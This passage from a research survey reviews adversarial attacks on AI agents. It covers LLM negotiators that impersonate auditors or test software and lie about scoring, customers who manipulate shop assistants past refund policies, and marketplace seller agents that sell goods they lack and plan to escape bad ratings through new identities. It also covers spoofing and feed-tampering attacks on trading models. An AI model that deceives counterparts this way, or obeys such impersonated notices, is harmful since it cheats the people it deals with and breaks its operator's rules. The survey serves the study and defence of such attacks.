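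An attacker with a surplus of 65 has taken 95 of the 100. The victim receives 5 and pays its cost of 30, so it loses 25, whereas refusing would have left it at zero. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such splits in all 20 games.

All six victims lost on average, including GPT-5.2, even though the attacker averaged only 39.1 against it, less than the 40 available. The attacker's and GPT-5.2's averages add up to 26, which is 65% of 40, so if they come from the same games, 13 of the 20 ended in a deal. In those 13, the attacker averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 lost about 20 on average. GPT-5.2 refused more often than the other victims, but when it accepted a deal, it did nearly as badly as the weakest of them.

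The caption mislabels the confidence intervals beside the attacker's results as intervals for the gain over the starting attacker. They centre on the attacker's surplus after the search. For Kimi-K2, the gain is 21.15, but the printed interval is 40.99 to 43.81. The error does not affect the main finding, because even the widest interval, 25.3 to 52.9 for GPT-5.2, lies above that model's starting surplus of 20.3.

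The attacker's profit rose for every victim in the other three games as well:

- In a trading game, the victim sold a day's use of a computer chip that cost it 40 to provide, and the attacker valued it at 80. Five of the six victims sold below cost on average, and GPT-OSS-120B's average price was about 20. GPT-5.2 was the exception.
- In a game about funding a shared project, each player gained 70 if their contributions reached 100. The attacker got GPT-OSS-120B to pay the full 100 in every game, a loss of 30 each time.
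- In an auction, both players valued the item at 30 and submitted one sealed bid each. Against GPT-OSS-120B the attacker's average surplus rose from 12.2 to 29.2, so it was winning at a price of less than 1. A losing bidder gets zero here, so the harm to the victim was a missed opportunity.

Wang, Politi and colleagues sorted the attacker's messages into groups and concluded that the attacker relied mainly on negotiating tactics such as urgency, anchoring (opening with an extreme price to pull later offers towards it) and invented constraints. Some examples fit that description, as when the attacker in the project game claimed a firm cap of 20 on its own contribution and later raised it to 40. But about half of the 21 groups they list consist of fake official notices or commands, in which the attacker poses as an auditor, a system administrator or the software running the test. In the ultimatum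 game, the attacker also lied about how the score is computed, so that a terrible split looked generous. Without figures on how often each tactic appeared, or how much each one gained the attacker, it is hard to say whether the models are poor bargainers or mainly too ready to obey anything that looks official.

That distinction affects how well the results apply to real negotiations. In a bare test environment, a model may be unable to reliably distinguish its opponent's messages from notices sent by the test software. If a company clearly labelled the counterpart's messages, some of these lies would probably stop working. False claims about deadlines and rival offers would still work, because a real counterpart could plausibly make them.

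### Rules distilled from the attacks

Wang, Politi and colleagues also used the attacks to protect the victim models. In the three games where a deal can leave a player worse off than no deal, they collected the episodes in which the victim had lost money. For the auction, they collected episodes in which the attacker had won for almost nothing. Each victim model read its own failed episodes and wrote a short list of notes on its recurring mistakes. The researchers put these notes at the start of the model's instructions and did not change its weights.

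The last column of the table shows the effect in the ultimatum game. The rules are only a few lines of text, but they raised every victim's average above zero, with gains ranging from 8 points for Kimi-K2 to 32 for GPT-OSS-120B. They had similar effects in the trading and project games, and the attacker stopped winning the auction for almost nothing. In the ultimatum game, the protected victims avoided the worst deals but still averaged only 1.6 to 9.3, while an equal split would have given them 20. They also earned much less than they had from the same opponent before its search.

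These figures come from replaying the attacker that had produced the failures. The simulated runner also withstood its old adversary after retraining, but then lost to new ones. Wang, Politi and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the protected models do well against newly optimised attackers in most settings and need further rounds of training in a minority, but they give no numbers. The games also used the same totals, costs and values every time, so both victim and attacker might have learned rules suited to those numbers.

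### Sellers who beg, insult or refuse to move

An attacker can put pressure on a buyer without optimising anything. Liu, Chen and colleagues instructed a seller model to play three difficult characters and tested several buyers against each. The begging seller pleads for a higher price, the insulting one threatens and abuses the buyer, and the unyielding one praises its own position and refuses nearly every offer. A buyer's score is its share of the gap between the seller's cost and its own budget. The buyer scores zero if there is no deal, and −1 if it offers more than its budget or breaks the required format.

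| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging seller | Insulting seller | Unyielding seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained to negotiate | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

The paper attributes the general-purpose models' weak results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", but the comparison with the neutral seller gives this little support. GPT-5.4 scored 0.40 against the neutral seller and 0.38 against the begging one, so begging explains little of its weakness.

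Insults coincided with a much larger drop. GPT-5.4 still seems to have reached a deal about nine times in ten, judging by the ratio between its overall score and its score on completed deals. But it paid more in those deals, capturing 14% of the available room, compared with 44% against the neutral seller. The insults may not be the reason, because a seller told to be aggressive may also concede less. The unyielding seller shows how much firmness can achieve without abuse. A buyer that pays such a seller almost its whole budget is still no worse off than with no deal, so a score near zero does not prove that the buyer made a mistake. The untrained Qwen model's score of −0.37 does prove a mistake, because a buyer can only score below zero by breaking its budget or the format.

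The trained buyer developed its tactics by training for profit against a single fixed seller model. It first learned that low opening offers were profitable, then went so low that sellers stopped agreeing, raised its offers, and finally returned to low offers with more persuasive messages. For the $70 item, it opened at $10 and settled at $30 after claiming that it could go no higher, although its budget was $56. Such a bluff is ordinary bargaining, and *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* notes that a car dealer's statements about its lowest price do not establish fraud. The trained buyer also scored 0.41 against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not trained against, while the best untrained buyer scored 0.18.

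A gap in ability between agents can cost users money even if nobody intends an attack. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of negotiations between buyers' and sellers' agents, found that users with less capable agents lose significant amounts of money to stronger agents.

### Customers who talk an assistant past its rules

A customer who wants a forbidden refund also negotiates, offering new reasons until the assistant gives in. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as shop assistants that could look up orders, issue refunds and change accounts. In the main experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol, also one of the six, played the customer and saw only the conversation, not the shop's written policy or the assistant's tools. Each attack gave the customer a plausible story and a set of tactics, such as urgency or a claim that a previous agent had approved the request,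 and let it adapt to the assistant's replies. In every case, the policy explicitly prohibited what the customer wanted.

The assistants failed in 39% of these conversations on average, ranging from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3. When the customer had the same goal but no prepared tactics, the failure rates ranged from 12% to 29%. These figures somewhat overstate how often the manipulation worked, because an assistant that resists the forbidden request also counts as failing if it then does not complete a permitted one, perhaps out of suspicion of the customer.

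In another version, the customer first asked for something harmless and unrelated, such as registering a person to collect an order, and attacked only after the assistant had done it. The average failure rate rose to 56%. Longer conversations alone do not seem to explain the rise. For the two assistants that Hashemi Rad and colleagues checked, attacks succeeded 57% of the time with the friendly opening and 40% of the time in conversations of similar length without it. Showing two assistants the full policy again just before the attack did not help. The customer can fill the assistant's record of the conversation with honest, pleasant exchanges even though it cannot edit that record, much as a driver can spend time moving a car into position.

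Two added safeguards checked each proposed action before it took effect. One used fixed rules to compare the action with the shop's records, and the other had a second model read the whole conversation. They lowered the average failure rate by 8 and 9 percentage points, but it was still about 30%.

### How much the protocol restrains

Inertia limits a hostile driver, and the risk of having to trade limits someone who places false orders. An attacker who sends messages in a negotiation faces neither limit, and the victim usually cannot check what the messages say. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, points out that traditional negotiation protocols assume rational parties, but a language model may respond to persuasion, anchoring or the way the other side frames an offer.

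The protocol's designer can decide how much influence an attacker has through messages. In the sealed-bid auction, the attacker could influence the victim's bid only through the chat before bidding. Without the chat, it could only have chosen its own bid. In the ultimatum game without text, the attacker could still make greedy offers and stall until the last turn, but it could not lie about the scoring.

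A protocol can also allow free talk but restrict the outcomes. Liu, Chen and colleagues used software that intercepts any reply in which their seller would go below its cost, so the buyer cannot talk the seller into a loss. A similar check in the ultimatum game, rejecting any share below 30, would have kept every victim at zero or above, but the attacker could still have taken 70 and left the victim with no gain.

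Marketplaces give attackers more options, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *BazaarBench*, a simulated second-hand market in which 100 language-model agents list goods, haggle and rate one another. Sellers can list items they do not own, and the platform does not reserve an item that a seller has promised to someone. Buyers can inspect goods if they meet the seller, but not before a shipment. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied the market and ran each copy for another week, with the model being tested controlling the same 20 agents. In some copies, they instructed all 20 agents to exploit other traders, which the agents could do only through the platform's ordinary actions.

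Under normal instructions, which did not tell sellers to cheat, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals were completed even though the item was missing or in worse condition than advertised. With instructions to exploit others, the share rose to 33.4%, and for GPT-5.4 it reached 55.5%. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly from selling things the sellers never had. The sellers did not have to learn their victims' weaknesses, because the victims accepted false statements that the platform did not check. All five tested models tried to promise the same item to several buyers under normal instructions, and did so more often when they had sales targets and deadlines. A buyer who receives nothing therefore cannot infer from the loss alone that the seller's owner meant to cheat.

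Second-hand markets rely on ratings to discourage such conduct, and ratings work only if a dishonest seller has to keep the same identity. *SoK* warns that one agent can create many identities to manipulate them. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) examined seller agents in simulated markets where reputation was the only safeguard, and checked the sellers' reasoning for plans to exploit it. Without being told to, sellers intended to escape a bad record by re-entering under a new identity in 63% of cases. In 43%, they planned to exploit the early rounds, before buyers' feedback had caught up. These percentages measure intentions, not completed frauds, but a platform that freely issues new identities enables such sellers to act on their intentions.

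## Electronic markets: attacks through orders

A seller in a negotiation can invent a rival buyer at no cost. A false order on an exchange is riskier, because another trader may accept it before the attacker cancels it. False orders can still mislead, because many trading programs treat other people's orders as evidence of where the price is heading.

### How an order enters every trader's data

A limit order is an offer to buy a number of shares at a stated price or lower, or to sell them at a stated price or higher. The limit order book holds the orders that are waiting to trade. The best bid is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, the best ask is the lowest price among the waiting sell orders, and the spread is the difference between them. When a new order meets the price of a waiting one, the exchange carries out the trade and removes the traded shares from the book. Otherwise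 the new order joins the queue at its price, where the exchange typically fills the oldest order first.

The exchange publishes these changes to everyone who follows the market, but usually without naming the traders, so a victim that suspects an attack cannot simply subtract the attacker's orders.

Trading programs often condense the book into a few numbers. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked programs that follow the size-weighted average price. This average multiplies each price by the number of shares at that price, adds up the results and divides by the total number of shares. Suppose the book holds 100 shares bid at $9.99 and 100 offered at $10.01:

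(100 × 9.99 + 100 × 10.01) / 200 = $10.00

An attacker now offers 50 more shares at $10.01:

(100 × 9.99 + 150 × 10.01) / 250 = $10.002

Nobody has traded and no other order has changed, but every program that follows this average records a rise of a fifth of a cent. The average rises because the formula gives more weight to the sell side of the book, where prices are higher, when that side grows, even though more shares for sale would normally suggest a lower price.

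In this example, x extra shares raise the average by x/(200 + x) cents. Offering 200 shares raises it by half a cent, and no number of shares can raise it by a full cent. An attacker who places orders only at prices already in the book can never push the average outside the range of those prices. Offering the 200 shares also commits the attacker to selling $2,002 worth of stock if a buyer appears.

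### Optimised orders against a price predictor

Goldblum and colleagues used recordings of Nasdaq's order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, with a snapshot every hundredth of a second. The victim models receive one minute of size-weighted averages, or 6,000 numbers, and predict whether the average ten seconds later will be clearly higher, clearly lower or about the same. The researchers set the boundaries so that "about the same" made up a third of the training cases. For each stock, they trained a linear model, a network of fully connected layers and an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what came before.

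The attacker chooses how many whole shares to add, at which of the ten best buying or selling prices, and when. The order stays in every later snapshot that includes its price until the recording shows a trade at that price. The simulation then treats the whole order as filled and removes it. Because orders persist in this way, the attacker cannot change each of the 6,000 snapshots separately, as someone editing the feed could.

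The usual norm bound makes little sense here, so the researchers limited the attacker's capital instead, capping the total value of the orders in one attack at $100,000. To find damaging orders, they calculated how the victim's error would change with each possible order, adjusted the orders accordingly and repeated this up to 200 times, stopping as soon as the prediction was wrong. For comparison, they placed random orders worth more than $2 million.

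| Stock and model | Normal accuracy | Change with random orders (points) | Change with optimised orders (points) | Average capital for a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford, fully connected | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.4% | −1.4 | −16.9 | $34,513 |
| General Electric, fully connected | 36.9% | −3.2 | −27.0 | $23,853 |
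| General Electric, LSTM | 35.7% | −2.6 | −15.1 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, fully connected | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

For Ford stock, the optimised orders turned four in five of the fully connected network's correct predictions into errors, although they made up only 0.4% of the shares in the order book. The attacker would need the capital but would rarely spend it, since few orders were filled within the minute. Excluding fees, an attack cost less than a dollar on average for every combination of stock and model.

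Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models withstand noise but not well-chosen orders. The second claim is better supported than the first. The fully connected Ford network was only about three points more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 33.3% of the time, and random orders removed that whole advantage. They could hardly have lowered its accuracy further, because a prediction that changes at random still has about a one-in-three chance of being right. The network's predictions may therefore have been quite unstable under random orders too. To lower accuracy to 7%, the well-chosen orders had to push each prediction away from the right answer.

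Nvidia was much harder to attack, although the fully connected network still lost eight points. A share of Nvidia cost about $180 at the time and a share of Ford about $9, so $100,000 would buy roughly 11,000 Ford shares but only 555 of Nvidia. Nvidia's trading volume was also about a fifth of Ford's. The search often produces orders for fractions of a share, and rounding them to whole shares spoils the attack, much as conversion to an 8-bit image erased the faintest Atari perturbations. A search designed for whole shares might do better, so Nvidia's resistance may depend partly on the search method.

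### Orders planned without knowing the future

No real trader could carry out those attacks, because the attacker knew which prediction would turn out to be right, saw the whole minute before choosing its first order, and had full access to the victim's parameters. Goldblum and colleagues therefore designed a second attack that needs none of this knowledge or access.

The attacker trains its own model on past data and searches for a single schedule of orders that pushes the prediction towards a chosen outcome, such as a fall, across many recordings. The schedule specifies the number of shares, the moment within the minute and the distance from the best price, so the attacker can use it on days not in its data. The researchers then ran the schedule on later Ford data and against other types of model. The table shows how often the schedule produced the chosen prediction when the victim would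 otherwise have correctly predicted something else.

| Victim | Schedule planned on the linear model | Schedule planned on the fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Fully connected network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The orders amounted to about 1% of the shares in the book. The LSTM had seemed the hardest of the three Ford models to fool in the first test, but it was the easiest to fool in this one. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that its gradients had given the first attack too little useful information.

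The schedules place orders on alternating sides of the book, which creates an artificial peak or dip in the average price. The victims had learned that such movements tend to reverse, so they predicted a reversal. The search used no description of spoofing, but it found a similar tactic by looking for misleading orders.

These results show that an outsider's orders can change a predictor's output, but not that the outsider could make money by doing so. The models were deliberately simple and barely better than chance, although Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable predictors are typically only a few points better than simple baselines. The success rates exclude the nearly two-thirds of cases that the attacked models already got wrong, and they are not compared with rates for random orders. A trading firm also uses rules to decide whether to act on a prediction.

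The most serious limitation is that the market is a recording from 2019, so traders' behaviour stays the same whatever the attacker adds to the order book. In a live market, some traders might cancel their orders, others might trade against the attacker, and the victim's own trades would move the price. Any of these effects could strengthen the attack or make it fail.

### Altering the feed instead of the market

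*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes an attacker who changes the prices the victim receives without disturbing the market itself. The attacker intercepts the data on its way to the victim, is a dishonest broker, or has broken into an honest broker's systems.

The attack targeted three neural networks that use 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall over the next five minutes. Without the attack, they were right about two-thirds of the time. The attacker prepared one fixed pattern for each stock and network and added it to the price feed, changing prices by about 0.02% on average, or roughly 27 cents on a share worth $1,100. The networks then predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases on average, up from probably about half, since half the test cases were real rises. Random changes of the same size moved the proportion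 by no more than two points. On IBM and Apple data, patterns made for one network worked against the others 93% to 95% of the time, perhaps because all three prepared their data with the same code.

The studies behind this 92% and the 10% to 40% for planned orders differ too much in their data, models and number of possible predictions to show that editing is several times more powerful. A better comparison is what each attacker would have to do to produce the same input. Nehemya and colleagues' attacker raises a recorded price by writing a different number, whereas a trader would have to buy shares, or get others to buy them, until the exchange reported that price.

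Nehemya and colleagues also doubt that attacks through orders are practical in busy stocks, where the order book may have changed completely by the time the orders arrive. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues found that heavily traded Ford was easier to attack than Nvidia. But their simulation places each order at exactly the intended moment, so it doesn't measure the effect of delays.

### Markets where other traders react

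Attackers have exploited live trading programs by learning how they react, as two Norwegian day traders did with a broker's automated pricing. Researchers study such reactions safely in artificial markets where every participant is a program.

*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) builds a very small simulated market with 40 investors and one market maker. About half the investors always want to buy, and the rest always want to sell. The market maker offers both to buy and to sell, and profits from the difference between its two prices. It raises its prices when the order book holds more buy orders than sell orders and lowers them when it holds fewer. The attacker does not know this rule. It trains a simple model to predict the next price movement from the public order book, calculates which changes to the book would mislead that model, and then tries to make those changes by placing orders.

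Much of the calculated change is lost in the last step. The calculation may call for a lower price on somebody else's order, or for fewer shares than the book contains, and the attacker cannot make either change. It therefore ignores the price changes, and it offers shares for sale where it should remove shares from the buying side. Each of its orders is for one lot, the smallest unit in the market, while the book holds an average of 16 to 19 lots at each of the prices nearest the middle.

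| | Market maker's average profit | Market maker's median profit |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 177,000 | 54,000 |
| Agent placing random orders | 71% of that | 95% of that |
| Attacker | 67% of that | 92% of that |

In tests on the prediction model alone, calculated changes did far more damage than random changes of the same size. In the market, nearly all of that advantage disappeared. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, and its presence cost the market maker about 58,000, while the investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000.

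Miot considers the results a demonstration that adversarial trading can work. They show more clearly how much weaker an attack can become when the attacker can change the data only by acting. However, Miot's attacker chose orders that would fool its own prediction model and never learned from the profits and losses that followed. An adversary trained in the market, as the Go and sumo adversaries were trained in their games, might have done better.

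*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman) uses a larger simulation to compare traders who ignore the order book with traders who learn from it to predict prices. False orders can directly deceive only the traders who learn from the book. Ignoring the book avoids this but discards useful information, because most of the orders in it are genuine. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended the model to measure how spoofing changes trading behaviour and the efficiency of the whole market.

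*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) measures the effect of spoofing on each kind of trader over 1,160 simulated days. The market contains 1,000 traders who rely on their own estimates of the stock's value and ten fast traders who predict short-term price movements from the order book. A spoofer buys shares, places buy orders slightly below the best bid, waits for the apparent demand to raise the price, sells its shares and cancels the orders.

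The ten fast traders lost money to the spoofer, and larger false orders hurt them more, up to a limit. The other traders did better than they had without the spoofer, which Byrd explains by saying that the fast traders could no longer exploit them. An attack on one program can therefore help the traders that program normally profits from, as it did in Miot's market.

Messages from Byrd's spoofer reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while those of the fast traders took at least 21 microseconds, over 600 times as long. This speed usually let the spoofer move its false orders out of the way before anyone traded against them. A slower attacker could not count on doing so.

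The amount of genuine trading also matters. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable, and did much less harm to other traders, in simulated markets with high liquidity, where there are plenty of orders to trade against. An attacker there has to add far more shares to change the balance of the book. This seems to conflict with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that Ford was easier to attack than Nvidia, but they counted wrong predictions, which are easier to cause when the attacker can place orders in small steps. Gu and colleagues measured profit, which depends on how far the price moves.

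### What a false order costs

The attacker's main risk is that somebody accepts the false order. Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, illustrate the trade-off with a small example. A trader wants two shares, and the book offers one at 10 and another at 11, so buying both now costs 21. If the trader waits one period, all prices rise by one with probability p and otherwise fall by one, so the shares will cost 23 or 19.

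While waiting, the trader can also place a false order to sell one share at a price one unit above the best ask. This makes the market look weaker and lowers p. But with probability q another trader buys that share, and the attacker then has to buy it back for one unit more than it received. The expected cost is

19 + 4p + q.

In a balanced market p is 0.5, and waiting without a false order costs 21 on average, the same as buying at once. If the false order lowers p to 0.4, the average cost becomes 20.6 + q, where q is the chance of having to sell. The trick then saves money if q is below 40%. If the false order lowered p only to 0.49, q would have to be below 4%.

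The full model allows larger orders at any distance from the best price. Manipulation is most likely to be profitable when prices respond strongly to the order book, buying and selling interest are evenly balanced, and the attacker has many shares to buy. Placing the false order some way from the best price also helps, because it still affects the balance there but few trades will reach it.

Other researchers have modelled false orders at the best price. According to Tao and colleagues, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) fitted such a model to market data and found that spoofing considerably raises the revenue from selling a holding. Tao and colleagues think false orders at that price are too likely to be executed.

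Unwanted trades are more dangerous than their probability suggests, because they tend to happen at bad moments. A false sell order is most likely to find a buyer when the price is rising, and the trader then has to buy back at a higher price. The average cost of under a dollar in the Nasdaq recordings does not reflect this, because it covers a single minute in which few orders led to trades and gains and losses on shares roughly cancelled out.

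An attacker also needs enough money or shares to honour its orders, even if it expects to cancel them. In the Ford attacks this came to about $24,000 for one minute of influence over one simple predictor. The attacker also pays fees whenever an order leads to a trade, and risks a fine where spoofing is illegal.

Competitors can spoil the attack by trading against the false orders or by reacting to the price movement before the attacker does. Tao and colleagues point out that several spoofers in one market might also cancel each other out, since one may want the price to rise while another wants it to fall. They avoid this complication by modelling a single spoofer whom nobody suspects.

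Despite these costs, some real traders on the Korean stock exchange seem to have profited from spoofing, according to a study by Lee and others that Tao and colleagues describe. The study also found that spoofers preferred volatile, low-priced shares in smaller companies. The preference for smaller companies fits Gu and colleagues' results, and the preference for low-priced shares fits the contrast between Ford and Nvidia.

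### Estimates from a cryptocurrency exchange

*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) examines how often these conditions arise in trading on Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Fabre and Challet trained a small neural network to predict how the price of Bitcoin or Ether would move over the next second from the recent flow of orders, taking into account each order's size and distance from the best price.

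They then considered each order from the point of view of a spoofer who wants to sell $100 worth of currency at the best ask and has placed a large buy order to attract buyers. The network predicted how the price would move with and without the large order. From these predictions, the researchers calculated the chance that the small sale would be filled, the chance that the large order would be filled by accident, and the cost of reversing it. They labelled the large order suspicious if the expected gain was positive.

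Over four days, traders placed about 88 million Bitcoin orders, of which 8.6 million were worth at least $4,500. About 31% of these large orders, and 7% of all orders, were suspicious, meaning that a spoofer with a small sale to make could have expected to gain by placing them. A suspicious order is not necessarily an attempt at spoofing. Many traders place large orders away from the best price for honest reasons, and the data do not show who placed an order or what else that person was trying to do.

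The gains are tiny. The calculation assumes a fee of 0.05% for trades that accept a waiting order and no fee for orders that wait. If the $100 sale goes through as planned, the spoofer saves at most 5 cents in fees, plus the spread. The average suspicious large order was worth about $25,000, and selling that much back after an accidental purchase would cost more than $12 in fees alone. Ignoring the spread, the scheme is profitable on average only if such an accident happens less than about once in 250 attempts. The 31% depends on the assumed $100 and would be higher for a larger sale, because a spoofer with more to sell would gain more from the same false order.

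Fabre and Challet regard the characteristics of the suspicious orders as support for their method. These orders were larger than other large orders and further from the best price (0.07% on average, compared with 0.04%). But the calculation favours orders that are large enough to move the price and far enough away to avoid a trade, so it partly produces this pattern. The price movements that followed are better evidence. In the next second, the price moved in the predicted direction by an average of 0.0015% after large suspicious orders and 0.0005% after other large orders. This suggests that the network can predict price movements, but not that the orders caused them, since a trader may place a large buy order because they already expect the price to rise.

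The study also found that large Bitcoin orders affected the predicted price of Ether more clearly than Ether orders affected that of Bitcoin. An attacker could therefore place false orders in one market and make its real trades in another. The comparison uses only ten sampled moments for each combination of size and distance. The paper also dates the training data to December 2022 and the tested orders to December 2024, without explaining the discrepancy.

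### Trading programs that learn to manipulate

A program can manipulate a market even if its owner never planned an attack. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd replaced the hand-written spoofer with a reinforcement-learning agent whose reward was its trading profit minus a small cost for each message. The agent could buy immediately, place buy orders slightly below the current price, sell, cancel, renew its orders or wait. Placing buy orders while it held shares raised the price at which it could sell them, and the agent learned to spoof as its most profitable strategy.

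The experiment's design made spoofing easier to discover. Byrd had checked beforehand that a simple spoofing rule built from the agent's few actions would be profitable, and the market contained fast traders known to be misled by spoofing. An agent with thousands of possible actions in a real market would have to search much longer. Even so, a developer who reviewed the list of actions would see nothing wrong, because none of them is improper by itself. When Byrd trained the agent to avoid sequences that resembled spoofing, it remained profitable but earned less.

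Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, argue more generally that any learning algorithm can come to manipulate the order book in this way without anyone intending it, because the manipulation lies in the sequence of actions. They also conclude that conditions on Nasdaq favour such learning.

Some earlier evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model already contained the effect that the agent was supposed to discover. In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), for example, spoofing is one of the available actions, and the model specifies that it improves the price. Tao and colleagues report that the trader in this early work always chose manipulation unless the market imposed extra costs or fines. That result is expected if manipulation always works, so it is little evidence of whether a program could learn to manipulate a market by itself.

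*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) studies how hard that discovery is in markets where a trade's effect on the price is not proportional to its size. If many small purchases push the price up further than one large sale pushes it down, a trader may be able to profit by buying in small pieces and selling all at once. But the trader first has to estimate these effects from noisy prices, and according to the paper, errors in the estimates can severely undermine the opportunity. An attacker whose estimates are only slightly wrong may therefore still lose money. The Go adversary avoided this problem because it could practise against an exact copy of its victim.

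Trading agents built from language models have so far shown little sign of discovering spoofing. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading tasks in a simulated market, and the only suspicious conduct its rules flagged was an agent accidentally trading with itself. These models chose orders once a minute in twelve-minute sessions and, unlike Byrd's agent, did not learn from their profits. The result therefore provides little evidence of how a language model trained to maximise trading profit would behave.

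A language model can also influence a market without placing an order. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) considers trading agents that use a language model to sway what other investors think. A misleading post could affect any program that gauges investors' mood from social media. Nobody can accept a post and force the attacker to trade, as they can with a false order.

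## When exploiting an agent reveals a flaw, and when it counts as an attack

Drivers who brake for no reason, sellers who stonewall and traders who place false orders all harm someone. That harm does not always mean that the victim's policy is flawed, or that the other party attacked the victim rather than competed with it. Either can be true without the other. A goalkeeper who learns a kicker's favourite side exposes a flaw through ordinary play, while a driver who rams a parked car attacks it without exposing a flaw.

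### Losses that a perfect agent would also suffer

In a zero-sum game such as the penalty kick, optimal play guarantees a minimum average score against any opponent, so a victim that averages less could have done better by playing differently. No driving policy can guarantee that a car avoids a collision, because a car cannot always escape a driver determined to hit it.

Suppose the attacker wants only to cause a crash. Let p(π) be the highest probability of a crash that any attacker can achieve against a car with policy π, and let p* be the lowest value of p that any policy could reach. Then

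p(π) = p* + [p(π) − p*].

The part in brackets is the policy's exploitability in this game, and p* is the harm that even a perfect driver would suffer. For a car boxed in by a queue, p* may be close to 1, so a crash there is almost no evidence against the policy.

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) trained a hostile car in a racing simulator to hit two automated drivers. The hostile car earned 200 points for a collision and lost points in proportion to its distance from the victim. One victim had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, and the other planned its movements with a model of how cars move. Over 100 runs, the hostile car took 51 seconds on average to hit the learned driver and 22 seconds to hit the other. Gleave and colleagues describe this threat model as similar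 to their own, but they studied only zero-sum games to exclude harm that the victim could not have avoided.

Comparing two victims partly solves this problem. If both face the same p*, subtracting one crash probability from the other cancels it out, and the remaining difference reflects their policies. But Behzadan and Munir measured time rather than probability, and they trained a separate attacker for each victim, so the learned driver may have lasted longer because its attacker was less skilled. The attackers' total rewards are even harder to interpret. The lower total was 13,900. At 200 points for each step credited with a collision, that requires at least 70 such steps, so the episodes must have continued after the first impact.

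A crash that nobody could have prevented at the last moment may still result from an earlier mistake. Behzadan and Munir mention research that found that TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for commercial aircraft, can lead aircraft in crowded airspace into states where a collision is inevitable. A test that examined only the last second before impact would miss this fault.

### Restricting the hostile car

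A tester can try to reduce p* to zero by limiting what the attacker may do. *ARC* (2021) trains a hostile car to make the vehicle behind it crash, but constrains the car's actions and states so that the follower can always avoid a collision and any crash is its own mistake. This only works if the limits are strict enough for the road conditions. *ARC* varies tyre-road friction widely, and braking that a follower can easily match on a dry road may make a crash unavoidable on a slippery one.

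In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) looked for attacks that an onlooker would take for ordinary driving. They tested two open-source systems in a simulator: openpilot, which assists a human driver, and Autoware, which can drive by itself under defined conditions. The hostile car had to obey traffic signals, stay on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance when following or changing lanes, and avoid hitting anyone. It could not brake and accelerate at the same time or use more than 60% of its braking, throttle or steering. At each step, the search tried several movements, rewinding the simulation after each, and kept the one that most reduced the victim's safety margin.

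The search found 219 attacks on openpilot, in at most 22% of the test cases, and 122 on Autoware, in at most 5%. The victim hit a third party's vehicle in 57.8% of the attacks, a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5%, and a fixed object in 7%.

One attack on openpilot shows a clear defect. The hostile car brakes in front of the victim, blocking its camera's view for about a second, and then speeds up and turns right. The victim fails to recognise the bend, drives straight on and hits a wall. Song and colleagues explain that openpilot uses only a limited number of past camera images. A human driver would have seen the bend before the other car blocked the view, and would have remembered it.

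The other attacks do not necessarily show a defect. The limits on the hostile car protect its driver from damage and blame, but they do not ensure that the victim can avoid a failure. About 27% of the attacks caused no collision and only broke one of seven safety rules that the researchers derived from American government standards. The car-following rule is broken when the time until the two cars would collide at their current speeds is shorter than the driver's reaction time plus the time needed to brake to a standstill. This can count a manageable situation as a failure. Suppose a follower travelling at 30 m/s is 30 metres behind another car and closing at 6 m/s, which leaves five seconds until impact. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car brakes at 8 m/s², stopping takes 5.25 seconds, which breaks the rule. But the follower only has to slow to the other car's speed, which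 uses about 11 of the 30 metres between them.

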